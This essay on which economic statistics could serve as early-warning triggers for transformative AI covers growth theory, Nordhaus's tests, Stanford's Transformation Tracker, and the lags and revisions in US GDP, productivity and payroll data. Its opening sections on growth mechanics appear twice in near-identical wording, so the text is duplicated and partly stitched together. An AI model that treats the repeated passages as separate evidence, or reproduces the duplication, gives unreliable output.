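# Economic Indicators as Early Warning Triggers for Transformative AI

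## Which statistics should move first, and what do they show now?

### Why growth would accelerate if capital could replace labour

An economy produces output from capital (machines, buildings, software) and labour. It can produce more capital but cannot quickly produce more workers. As long as machines need people to work with them, the number of workers limits output, and each additional machine adds less. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. When it is below one, the scarcer input limits total output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, puts today's elasticity at no higher than one. Rich countries have therefore had to grow by making each worker more productive, which they have done at around 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

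Now let machines do everything that workers do. In the simplest case output becomes

Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of capital, L the number of workers, A what a unit of capital produces in a year and B what a worker produces. The term AK no longer depends on L at all. If people reinvest a share s of output and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year, then capital, and output with it, ends up growing at about sA − d. Take A = 0.5, s = 0.3 and d = 0.05, which are round numbers for illustration only. Growth is then 10% a year without a single new invention. If better technology doubles A, growth goes to 25%, and it keeps on rising for as long as A does.

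Natural resources would slow this down but probably not prevent it. In Trammell and Korinek's model with a fixed supply of land, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that does not go to reproducible capital. If capital earns 33% of income, growth is 1.5 times the rate of technical progress. If full automation leaves land earning 5% and capital 95%, growth is 20 times that rate.

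Estimates of the speed differ enormously. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an essay based on US input-output tables, estimates that a fully automated economy would double in about a year with no other technical progress, or in about two years at moderate savings rates. Jones and Tonetti calibrate a model of automation to the historical record and find an acceleration they call "remarkably slow". They attribute this to "weak links". If tasks substitute poorly for one another, the few that still need people limit output even after machines have taken over most of the rest. So the disagreement is largely about whether automation reaches the last tasks. In the weak-links case, AI could take over a great deal of work while GDP growth looked ordinary, so watching GDP could miss the change.

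### From the mechanism to an order of events

With output growing and hours of work flat, labour productivity (output per hour) has to rise. Capital's share of income, AK/(AK + BL), rises towards 100% and labour's share falls towards zero. Computers and software replace the workers, so information capital should make up a growing share of the capital stock, and all of it needs power. Real interest rates should also rise because capital earns more.

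Some of these predictions are less certain than they look. Total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that additional capital and labour do not explain, rises only if A does, so an economy that grew at 10% a year by copying existing machines would show hardly any TFP growth. The capital share may not rise either. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines build machines without human labour, but labour still receives a constant fraction of the cost of consumer goods. Growth then takes off while the labour share stays the same. They treat this as an edge case, and I see no reason in their model to expect it. Wages are not a useful indicator because they may rise or fall depending on resources and on which technologies firms develop.

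## Which statistics should move first, and what do they show now?

### Why growth would accelerate if capital could replace labour

An economy makes its output from capital (machines, buildings, software) and labour. It can produce more capital, but not more workers on a useful timescale. While every machine still needs people around it, the number of workers limits output, and each additional machine adds less. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace the other. When it is below one, the scarcer input limits total output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the growth models, puts today's elasticity at no higher than one. Rich countries have therefore had to grow by making each worker more productive, which they have done at around 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

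Now let machines do everything that workers do. In the simplest case output becomes

Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of capital, L the number of workers, A what a unit of capital produces in a year and B what a worker produces. The term AK does not depend on L at all. If people reinvest a share s of output and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year, then capital, and output with it, ends up growing at about sA − d. Take A = 0.5, s = 0.3 and d = 0.05, which are round numbers for illustration only. Growth is then 10% a year without a single new invention. If better technology doubles A, growth goes to 25%, and it keeps rising for as long as A does.

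Natural resources would slow this down but probably not prevent it. In Trammell and Korinek's model with a fixed supply of land, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that does not go to reproducible capital. If capital earns 33% of income, growth is 1.5 times the rate of technical progress. If full automation leaves capital earning 95% and land 5%, growth is 20 times that rate.

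Estimates of how quickly automation would accelerate economic growth differ enormously. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an essay based on US input-output tables, estimates that a fully automated economy would double in about a year with no other technical progress, or in about two years at moderate savings rates. Jones and Tonetti calibrate a model of automation to the historical record and find an acceleration they call "remarkably slow". They attribute this to "weak links". If tasks substitute poorly for one another, the few that still need people limit output even after machines have taken over most of the rest. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether automation reaches the last tasks. If weak links do limit output, AI could take over a great deal of work while GDP growth looked ordinary.

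### From the mechanism to an order of events

With output growing and hours of work flat, labour productivity (output per hour) has to rise. Capital's share of income, AK/(AK + BL), approaches 100% and the labour share approaches zero. Computers and their software replace the labour, so information capital should make up a growing share of the capital stock, and all of it needs power. Real interest rates should also rise, because capital earns more.

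Some of these predictions are less firm than they look. Total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that additional capital and labour do not explain, rises only if A does, so an economy that grew at 10% a year by copying existing machines would show hardly any TFP growth. The prediction about the capital share also has an exception. In what Trammell and Korinek treat as an edge case, machines build machines unaided while labour still receives a constant fraction of the cost of consumer goods, and growth accelerates without changing the labour share. Wages are a poor indicator because they may rise or fall in these models.

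As a rough guide, growth accounting implies that spending on computers and power has to rise before information capital's share of income does, and that this share has to rise before output growth can take off. Output growth is an average of the growth of effective capital and the growth of labour, weighted by their shares of income. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that information capital grows by 30% a year. If it earns 4% of national income, it adds 1.2 percentage points to output growth. If it earns 20%, it adds 6 points.

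*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) simulates an economy in which capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25. Growth passes 20% a year at about the point where capital's share of income passes 80%, and it exceeds the range of the paper's chart after about 70 years.

The series that should move early are also the least specific to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but far faster. Companies can invest heavily in data centres because they expect AI to be profitable, whether or not it ever is. Very fast output growth would be much harder to explain by other causes, but it comes last. Computing can also expand a long way before it shows up in electricity figures, because each computation needs far less power than it once did. Nordhaus estimated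 that the power needed had fallen roughly ten-trillion-fold since the early computer ENIAC.

A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that starts a stated response when a statistic crosses a stated threshold. A relief trigger would release economic aid, and a safety trigger would tighten safeguards on AI. The order in which the series move suits relief triggers better than safety triggers. Relief is meant to replace lost income, and a falling labour share is a close sign of that loss, so it is of some use even if it arrives along with the harm. A rule that tightens AI safety measures has to take effect before AI systems become hard to control, so it would have to rely on computing investment and information capital, where false alarms are most likely.

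### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus calls runaway growth a "singularity" and, for practical purposes, dates it to when growth passes 20% a year. The published article, Nordhaus (2021), has six tests for whether it is coming, and the 2017 manuscript gives the result of each on US data up to about 2015. Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab has since built a monthly scoreboard, the Transformation Tracker, on three of the six. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains the choice of those three.

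| Test | Nordhaus's result | In the Tracker? |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous: estimates cluster around one | No: hard to estimate promptly and consistently |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative: TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Yes |
| Rising capital share | Positive: up by close to 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Yes |
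| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Negative: the ratio had drifted down since 1960 | No: direction of the effect unclear |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive, but more than a century from the threshold | Yes |
| Rising productivity growth that official accounts miss | Negative: no broad surge in industries outside IT | No: nobody maintains regular estimates |

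Nordhaus's two positive results were weak. He extended the capital share's trend since 2000 and found that the share would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. He warned that economists did not understand why the share was rising, so a link to computers remained a guess.

Stanford's lab leaves out the capital–output ratio because it expects the ratio to rise and then fall, which would make it a poor warning sign. In its view, certain kinds of capital will multiply early on, before automation has raised output much, and the ratio will fall later as each unit of capital produces more. In the equation above, once labour hardly matters, K/Y is 1/A, which shrinks as A grows. Nordhaus differs on the theory because he counts capital in efficiency units, so that a faster computer is more capital, and on that count capital should grow much faster than output.

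The tests have changed before. Nordhaus (2015), the first draft, also tested whether capital goods prices were falling faster and whether wages were accelerating. Both tests came out negative, and neither is among the six later tests.

The lab kept three tests and added output growth, labour productivity growth, the real interest rate on ten-year government bonds, primary energy consumption and electricity generation. It also tracks the network-adjusted private capital share, which is the part of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counting every supplier down the chain. At 100%, machines would be making machines with no paid human work at any stage. The lab tracks this share for electronics and for whichever sector has the highest value. It splits information capital into three series, which brings the total to 12.

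### How the Tracker grades an indicator

The lab grades each indicator as contradictory, neutral, mild or strong evidence of transformation. It first applies a logit transformation, ln(p/(1 − p)), to shares so that they, like growth rates, have no ceiling or floor. Then it fits a straight-line trend to the data from the start of the sample, typically 1997, up to 2019. The model allows for autoregressive errors, meaning that a year above trend makes another year above trend more likely. Without them, the ordinary drift in economic series would be mistaken for a real change.

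The researchers then use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by simulation. They generate an artificial history from the fitted model, refit the model to that history, and use the refitted version to simulate the years after 2019. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of values the indicator might have taken if nothing had changed. They then compare a one-year moving average of the real data with that distribution. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. Anything between the 20th and 80th is neutral.

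The important choice here is how to define "nothing changed". The lab holds the trend flat from its fitted 2010 value and centres all the simulated paths there, rather than carrying the old trend forward. Its reasons are that an indicator that had been falling must climb back to a higher level before it counts in favour, and one that had been rising gets credit for keeping its gains. But this means a steadily rising series can earn a "strong" grade without speeding up. By 2026, a series that has stayed on its trend is 16 years' growth above the centre of the simulated paths, and more than half of that growth came before 2020. The grade is therefore evidence that the series has not stayed flat since 2010, which is much weaker than evidence that it has accelerated.

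### The twelve readings

The latest readings carry the date 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | Grade | Stanford Digital Economy Lab's observation |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Software and R&D as a share of private nonresidential fixed assets | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Real interest rate | Mild | Elevated, not decisively outside the historical range |
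| Information processing equipment as a share of nonresidential equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Recovered since the pandemic and rising |
| Electricity generation growth | Mild | Slight uptick |
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
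| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest sector | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
| Primary energy consumption growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |

That makes two strong, four mild and six neutral. In May, *AI Economic Indicators* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) listed two strong, three mild and seven neutral. The real interest rate has since moved from neutral to mild. The lab's comment on it is identical in the earlier version of the page, so the rate presumably only just crossed the threshold.

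Six of the Tracker's 12 indicators are graded mild or higher. An indicator for which nothing has changed still has a 20% chance of landing at the 80th percentile or above, which is enough for a mild grade, so chance alone would produce an average of 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 such grades. If the indicators were independent, the probability of getting six or more by chance would be about 2%, which would make the current result quite unusual.

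But the indicators are not independent. Output growth is used to calculate both productivity series, software is part of two of the three information-capital series, and electricity is a large part of energy use. Correlation leaves the expected number of indicators crossing the line at 2.4 but makes large departures from it more common. If the indicators were independent, the standard deviation of the count would be 1.4, and six would be 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. If crossings had a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of indicators (an assumption, not an estimate), the standard deviation would be about 2.9, and six would be only 1.3 standard deviations above the mean.

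The flat baseline is an even bigger problem. Both strong grades belong to shares that were rising long before modern AI. In Nordhaus's 2015 draft, software made up almost none of the private capital stock in 1960, 0.7% in 1990 and 1.6% in 2012, while research and development rose from 1.5% to 2.8% to 3.6%. These shares only had to continue that trend to get a high grade. Without those two series, four of the remaining ten grades are mild, compared with the two expected by chance. Even if the series were independent, chance would produce four or more mild grades about 12% of the time.

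Some of the mild readings may well reflect AI. The share of information processing equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since recovered, and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), documents a sharp rise in data-centre investment. Companies buy these things to produce AI, and the growth accounting gives reason to look at them first. The series that would register AI replacing labour on a large scale are nearly all neutral. A Federal Reserve research note (2026) similarly examines whether AI's effects stay concentrated in investment or start to reach the labour market and aggregate productivity, and finds limited signs of the latter. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

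### Productivity and the labour share at the end of 2026

*Productivity and Costs* (2026), released by the Bureau of Labor Statistics on 8 December, reports more striking figures for the US nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026.

| Labour productivity growth | % a year |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |
| Current business cycle, from late 2019 | 2.3 |
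| Previous business cycle, late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 |
| Average since 1947 | 2.2 |

The 2.4% is revised up from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate of 2.1%. It is clearly faster than growth in the 2010s, but ordinary for the whole period since 1947. The improvement since 2019 has left output per hour about 5% higher than it would have been at the old pace. Growth has been much weaker in manufacturing, where productivity fell by 0.1% over the year and has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019.

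AI could explain some of the improvement, but not most of it. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup mostly predates generative AI and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity is small so far. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that a small set of industries accounts for most of the gains since 2022. Productivity did grow faster in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the aggregate shift. Syverson (2026) finds a positive correlation between sectors' AI adoption in 2025 and the change in their contribution to productivity growth, but he calls the results mixed because it is unclear whether chance alone could have produced the correlation.

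Simpler explanations than AI may account for the growth in labour productivity. Workers produce more per hour when they have more equipment, which raises labour productivity without raising total factor productivity (TFP). The San Francisco Fed's TFP index has grown only modestly while labour productivity grew solidly. Economists at the bank BMO point to investment in semiconductors, clean energy and infrastructure, and to workers who left restaurants and shops during the pandemic for more productive sectors. Such a shift between sectors gives average productivity a one-time increase rather than continuing growth.

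A lasting acceleration in productivity growth may still have begun. In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) find no strong evidence of one in two standard measures, but note that the mixed signals resemble the early stages of the 1990s surge.

The labour share is the more eye-catching number. Workers received 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share falls when the labour cost of a unit of output rises more slowly than its price. Over the year, hourly pay rose by 4.2% and output per hour by 2.4%, so labour cost per unit rose by 1.8%. Consumer prices, a rough stand-in for the price of that output, rose by about 3.5%. The difference went to non-labour income, and profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7%.

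The theory predicts a record low in the labour share, but a long decline can produce one without speeding up. If labour gets 52.7%, the non-labour share is 47.3%, and at Nordhaus's pace of 0.47 points a year it would reach 80% around 2096. A decade ago, he projected 2100. The definitions may not match exactly, but there is no sign here that the decline has sped up much. By contrast, under the extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the labour share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, or nearly 4 points a year.

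The capital share is also calculated as whatever income remains after labour compensation. Nordhaus notes that this includes depreciation, mineral royalties, the income of the self-employed and even some pay for work. Depreciation is especially important here because computers and software wear out or go out of date faster than buildings. As firms shift towards them, more of the measured capital share is spent on replacing old equipment, which doesn't make the owners richer.

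A relief trigger tied to a record-low labour share would have gone off on 8 December, even though Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on the labour market are small and somewhat mixed. A trigger tied to the speed of the fall, say 2 points a year, would better distinguish the Korinek scenario from the old trend. A safety trigger tied to productivity growth could instead go off too late. Annual growth of 2.4% is far below any threshold that would suggest transformative AI, yet companies are already building data centres on a scale that shows in the national accounts.

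## How late and how wrong are official statistics?

Two agencies produce most of the US figures a trigger could use. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures jobs, unemployment and productivity, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) measures GDP and investment. Both publish a first estimate from incomplete data and then revise it, sometimes for years. Anyone who writes a trigger has to decide whether the first estimate or a later revision activates it.

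### When the figures come out

| Series | Period it describes | First release | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | One week in the middle of a month | 1–7 days after the month ends | Seasonal factors only |
| Payroll employment | Pay period that includes the 12th of the month | Same day as the unemployment rate | In each of the next two months, then at two yearly benchmarks |
| GDP | Quarter | About 30 days after the quarter ends | At about 60 and 90 days, every September, and more thoroughly about every five years |
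| Labour productivity | Quarter | Within 40 days | About 30 and 90 days after the first release, then as GDP and hours change |
| Employer tax records | Each month, collected quarterly | About 150 days | Up to four times |
| TFP by industry | Year | About 480 days | As data on output, capital and hours change |

The GDP dates come from the release cycle described in *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (BEA, 2026). The productivity dates come from a BLS working paper, *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024).

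The last two delays each come from a single release. BLS published its *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), which uses employer tax records for March 2026, on 28 August, 150 days after that month ended. BEA (2026) lists 27 April 2026 as the publication date of the industry growth accounts for years up to 2024. BLS usually publishes a headline TFP figure for the private business sector sooner, around March of the following year, when the first months of the year it covers are already more than a year old.

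Countries publish GDP at different speeds. China's statistics bureau usually publishes quarterly GDP less than three weeks after the quarter ends. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis takes 30 days, though it calls its estimate the world's timeliest, and the UK's first quarterly estimate takes about six weeks.

Counting from the end of the quarter understates the age of GDP data. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) came out on 29 October, 29 days after the quarter ended. The average day of the 92-day quarter fell 46 days before its end, so it was 46 + 29 = 75 days old at release. The first day, 1 July, was 120 days old. The unemployment rate, by contrast, describes a week that ended about three weeks before its release.

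Growth rates take even longer to reflect a change, because BEA compares average output in one quarter with average output in the quarter before. Suppose growth jumps from 2% a year to 10% on the first day of a quarter. Output rises above its old path only gradually, so the quarter's average reflects half of the acceleration, and the first GDP release shows growth of 6%. The full 10% appears in the next quarter's release, seven months after the jump. If growth jumps in the middle of a quarter, the first release shows only 3%. A safety trigger set at 8% could go off seven months late even if BEA measured everything perfectly.

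### Why the first figures change

BEA makes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP before many of its sources have reported. It fills the gaps by using preliminary survey results and extending past trends, as Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024) explain in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*. Some stand-ins are indirect, such as the heating degree days mentioned by Glaser and colleagues, which measure how cold the weather has been. Over the next two months, BEA replaces many of these stand-ins with real data.

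More complete sources take longer. Some tax records arrive only after years, and the Economic Census, a national survey of businesses, takes place every five years. BEA then adjusts its older estimates to match these sources, a process called benchmarking. Both agencies also remove seasonal patterns, such as the rise in young people looking for work each summer. They estimate these patterns from past years, so each new year of data changes the patterns and the figures they published long ago.

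Statistical agencies also change their definitions. In 1999 BEA began to count software that firms write for their own use as investment, and in 2013 it added research and development and artistic originals. The 2013 revision raised GDP for 2011 by 3.1%, but added only 0.17 percentage points a year to average growth between 1995 and 2011. Estimates of growth in single quarters changed by as much as 2.5 points in either direction. A new definition could set off a safety trigger based on investment in software or research even if the economy had not changed.

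Extending past trends is probably the most damaging of these causes for detecting AI-driven change, because it works worst when the economy leaves its trend. During the pandemic, for example, employment collapsed in the last two weeks of March 2020, mostly after the period the surveys covered. BLS's usual method would have put first-quarter productivity growth at −5.2% a year. An emergency adjustment based on new unemployment insurance claims changed this to −2.5%, and by the second revision the figure was −0.3%. For the following quarter, BLS first published 7.3% and eventually revised it to 10.6%.

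### How large the revisions to GDP are

BEA publishes its first estimate of quarterly GDP growth about 30 days after the quarter ends and its third at about 90 days. In 2000–2024, the two estimates differed by an average of 0.52 percentage points, up or down. (Quarterly growth rates here are annualised, meaning the growth over a whole year if the quarter's pace continued.) BEA says these revisions have more than halved since 2010–14. The Census Bureau has supplied some of its data sooner since 2015, which should have helped.

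Later revisions are larger. Fixler and colleagues compared early GDP estimates for 1999–2022 with the latest available ones and found an average revision of 1.21 points from the first estimate and 1.19 points from the third. The third estimate comes two months after the first but is barely more accurate by this measure, so a trigger based on GDP might as well use the first.

The investment figures are much less reliable. The average revision to growth from the first estimate to the latest was 1.1 percentage points for consumer spending, 4.7 points for equipment and intellectual property (which include computers and software), and 8.3 points for business structures (which include data-centre buildings). Growth of 30% a year in such investment would still be visible despite errors of this size, but a safety trigger might miss a moderate pickup.

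BEA's staff consider the early estimates reliable because revisions seldom change the broad picture. The first estimate of GDP growth in current dollars had the same sign as the latest one 97% of the time. The exceptions Fixler and colleagues list are the recovery from the technology bust of the early 2000s, the first quarters of the Great Recession, and the pandemic. These are the kind of sharp changes a trigger is meant to catch, so the overall record is not very reassuring.

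The past year has had both good and bad first estimates:

| Quarter | First estimate of GDP growth, % a year | Later estimate | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.4 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.0 | 2.1 | +0.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.5 | 2.2 | +0.7 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.4 | 4.3 | +0.9 |

Estimated GDP growth for the end of 2025 fell with each revision. It fell to 0.7% in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025*, then to 0.5% by the summer, and a chart published by Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows 0.2%. The estimate for early 2026 changed little overall, but Haver Analytics reported that it fell from 2.0% to 1.6% and then rose to 2.1%, largely because BEA cut its estimate of import growth from 21.1% to 11.8%.

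The first estimates showed growth rising by 2 percentage points between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, but later estimates put the rise at 4.1 points. Someone watching for an acceleration would have seen only about half of it in the first releases.

### Why productivity figures are worse

Estimates of labour productivity are affected by errors in both output and hours. Glaser and colleagues compared the first estimate of productivity growth with the estimate five years later, when further revisions had become negligible, for each of the 64 quarters from 2000 to 2015. The average revision was 1.64 percentage points, ignoring direction, and the standard deviation was 2.17. A typical revision to a single quarter was almost as large as productivity growth itself. The first estimates were also too high on average, showing growth of 2.18% compared with 1.86% in the five-year estimates.

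The revisions came mainly from output. For quarters up to 2010, revisions to output growth levelled off at about 1.7 percentage points after five years, while revisions to hours levelled off at about 0.9 points after two.

The study also found that the first estimate accounted for 46% of the variation in the five-year estimates, and the second revision, about 130 days after the quarter, accounted for 60%. A forecaster starting from the first estimate would have needed a range 4.7 points wide to be right about the five-year figure 70% of the time. First-quarter figures were the least reliable. The early revisions did not predict the later ones, apparently because they have different causes. In the first months BEA replaces projections with real data, and later it mostly changes its methods, sources and definitions.

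In *Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?*, Jacobs and van Norden (2016) give two reasons why productivity is harder to estimate accurately than output or employment. First, firms that produce more usually also employ more people, so productivity varies less than output, and an error of a given size is larger relative to that variation. Second, errors in output and hours don't cancel out. If BEA revised output up by 1% whenever BLS revised hours up by 1%, productivity would stay the same, but the two revisions are only loosely related, with a correlation that Glaser and colleagues put at 0.17.

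In the third quarter of 2026, a revision to GDP growth led to a larger revision to productivity growth. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes the revision of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3% mainly to investment and consumer spending. Productivity covers only the nonfarm business sector, which is about three-quarters of GDP and leaves out government and other parts that BEA revises little. The 0.9-point revision to GDP therefore raised growth in business output by 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered growth in hours by 0.1 points. Together, these changes raised productivity growth from 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest since the third quarter of 2020. Economists polled by Reuters had expected 4.5% (Mutikani, 2026).

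Averaging over a year makes revisions smaller. If revisions to successive quarters were independent, their standard deviation for four-quarter growth would be half that for a single quarter, or about 1.1 points. That is still more than the 0.8-point pickup in productivity growth since 2019, though the pickup is an average over nearly seven years and so is more reliable than any single year's figure.

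How much these delays and errors matter depends on the threshold. A safety trigger set at 10% productivity growth could tolerate an error of one or two percentage points, and its main problem would be delay. If the threshold were 3%, revisions alone could set off the trigger or keep it from going off, even before accounting for normal fluctuations in productivity.

### The payroll revisions

A relief trigger is more likely to use jobs than productivity. Each month BLS asks a sample of employers how many people are on their payrolls. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by the congressional audit office, shows that in 2024 about 60% of the employers had replied in time for the first release and about 90% by the third. It also shows that BLS first reported a gain of 187,000 jobs for July 2023, then revised it over the next 18 months to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and finally 148,000.

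The estimated monthly change in employment has a margin of error of about 130,000 jobs at the 90% confidence level until the yearly benchmark. That was tolerable when the economy was adding 200,000 jobs a month. In the third quarter of 2026 the average gain was 63,000, so one month's figure was not enough to tell whether employment was rising or falling. USAFacts' *Ask an Analyst* (2026) puts the average change between the first and third releases at about 57,000 jobs, nearly as much as the average gain. Some revisions are much larger. In August 2025 BLS cut its figure for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000. President Trump then dismissed the agency's commissioner.

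The survey also misses businesses that open or close. As Decker (2026) explains in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, BLS calculates job growth from workplaces that replied in two consecutive months. A new workplace cannot enter the sample until at least a year after its first hire, and one that has shut down does not reply. To compensate, BLS assumes that openings and closures move together, and adds a forecast based on about five years of tax records. In the year to March 2025, the forecast accounted for more than 70% of the private-sector job growth in the monthly releases. If AI put many firms out of business, or allowed new ones to start with hardly any staff, a forecast based on earlier years would be slow to reflect it. Since the January 2026 figures, BLS has also used each month's survey replies in the forecast, which should reduce the problem.

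BLS works out each month's total by applying a growth rate to the previous month's total, so errors accumulate. Once a year it replaces the March total with a near-complete count of jobs, taken mostly from the unemployment insurance records that employers must file. These benchmark revisions have recently been as follows, before seasonal adjustment:

| Month | Preliminary revision | Final revision | Latest revision as % of employment |
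|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 | −0.4 |
| March 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 | −0.5 |
| March 2026 | −79,000 | Due February 2027 | −0.1 |

BLS's annual benchmark revisions to payroll employment averaged 0.2% in either direction over the ten years before the 2025 benchmark, according to its *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). BLS revised the seasonally adjusted figure for March 2025 down by 898,000, the largest revision since 2009. Using the preliminary estimate of that revision, the Economic Policy Institute calculated in *Today's BLS preliminary benchmark revisions are necessary for timely and accurate data* that the economy had added about 70,600 jobs a month in the year to March 2025, compared with the 146,500 BLS had originally reported.

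The correction was also late. BLS gave its preliminary estimate of the error in September 2025 and corrected the official series in February 2026, 22 months after the overcount began to build up in April 2024. Even then, the benchmark could not show when the slowdown happened, because BLS spreads the March error evenly over the preceding months.

In the same release, BLS cut its estimate of job growth for calendar year 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, or from about 49,000 a month to 15,000, Reuters reported. A relief trigger set to activate when job growth averages less than 30,000 a month over a year would not have activated on the original figures. The revised figures would have activated it, but only after the year was over.

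Analysts disagree about why the overcount was so large. The Economic Policy Institute suggests that slower immigration and slower business creation made the sample less representative. The Washington Examiner's *Payroll jobs number revised down by over a million for 2025* points to falling response rates and to unauthorised immigrants, who may appear in the employer survey but not in the tax records. If the tax records do miss these workers, some of the jobs that BLS removed existed. BLS describes the revision as the difference between two counts that each contain errors.

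The preliminary figure for March 2026 is much better, but partly because errors in different industries offset one another. BLS had counted 154,600 too many jobs in retail and 135,100 too few in transport and warehousing. In the information sector, which includes software publishing and data processing, it had counted 87,000 too few, or 3% of the sector's jobs. Anyone looking for AI's effects by industry would have been further off than the headline figure suggests. The total error is also small relative to total employment but large relative to job growth. The American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* notes that it lowers average growth over the year from 18,000 jobs a month to 11,000, a cut of more than a third. The Forum thinks better methods may explain the improvement, but so may a labour market with little hiring or firing, which is easier to predict.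 In the second case, the improvement would disappear in the kind of upheaval a trigger is meant to detect.

### Missing months and missing answers

A government shutdown interrupted the figures in the autumn of 2025. BLS published October's payroll number in December, together with November's. It could collect the October payroll data afterwards because employers keep records. The unemployment rate depends on interviewing people about what they did in a particular week, which BLS could not do afterwards, so the United States has no official rate for October 2025. BEA had to estimate missing October prices for its GDP figures. A second, partial shutdown delayed the February 2026 jobs report by a few days. A trigger that requires three consecutive months above a threshold has no defined result if one month's figure is missing.

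Fewer people and firms are answering the surveys, too. The American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* compared 2014 with 2024:

| Survey | Response rate in spring 2014, % | Response rate in spring 2024, % |
|---|---|---|
| Households (unemployment rate) | 88.8 | 69.7 |
| Employers (payrolls) | 63 | 43.5 |
| Job openings and labour turnover | 68 | 33.2 |

The payroll survey's response rate here is lower than the 60–90% that GAO gives because it also counts employers who never agreed to take part. The household survey's response rate has since fallen further, to 64% in November 2025. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* describes this as the lowest in recent history.

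A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who refuse differ from those who answer. Otherwise it just makes the results less precise, and BLS cautions that response rates are a poor guide to bias. GAO found that studies by agency staff had detected only limited effects on the accuracy of the household survey. BLS has not released its assessments of the employer survey, partly because it had trouble linking the survey to more complete records. GAO recommended that it publish one.

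In the UK, the response rate of the Labour Force Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, fell below 20% in 2023. That October, the Office for National Statistics suspended the survey's estimates and published substitutes based on tax and benefit records. It resumed the survey's estimates in early 2024 with a warning about their quality. For several months, a relief trigger tied to the official unemployment rate would have had no proper figure to use.

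### The unemployment rate

BLS publishes the unemployment rate about three weeks after the survey week and afterwards changes only the seasonal factors. No other series in the first table is both as quick and as little revised, so the unemployment rate is the most practical choice for a rule that must be applied as soon as a number is published.

Small revisions to the unemployment rate do not prove that it is accurate. BLS revises its payroll estimates against tax records, which are a more complete count. It has no such count of unemployed people, so any error in the survey stays in the series. If people who have stopped answering the survey are more likely to be out of work, BLS has no benchmark that would reveal it.

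The unemployment rate also covers only one of the ways AI could harm workers. It is the share of the labour force that is out of work and looking for a job. People who lose their jobs and stop searching are not counted, and people who move to a worse-paid job count as employed. In July 2026 payrolls fell by 23,000, yet the unemployment rate edged down to 4.1%. A relief trigger based on this rate would catch a wave of layoffs quickly but could miss lower pay, early retirement and young people who never find a first job.

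The unemployment rate is of little use as a safety trigger because it does not measure output, investment or the division of income. The July rate of 4.1% did not reflect the changes in the quarter that began that month, when productivity growth reached 4.9% and the labour share fell to its record low. An AI company could train a far more capable model, and build the data centres to run it, without changing the unemployment rate.

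## How long does it take to recognise that growth has changed?

Even if the 4.9% figure for US productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 were exact and never revised, economists could not tell from it whether productivity had started to grow faster for good. Output per hour also fluctuates because firms keep staff on through slack periods and work them harder when orders return, and because the mix of industries changes. Economists need several more readings to rule out these causes, and this recognition lag adds to the publication lag, the wait for the first figures.

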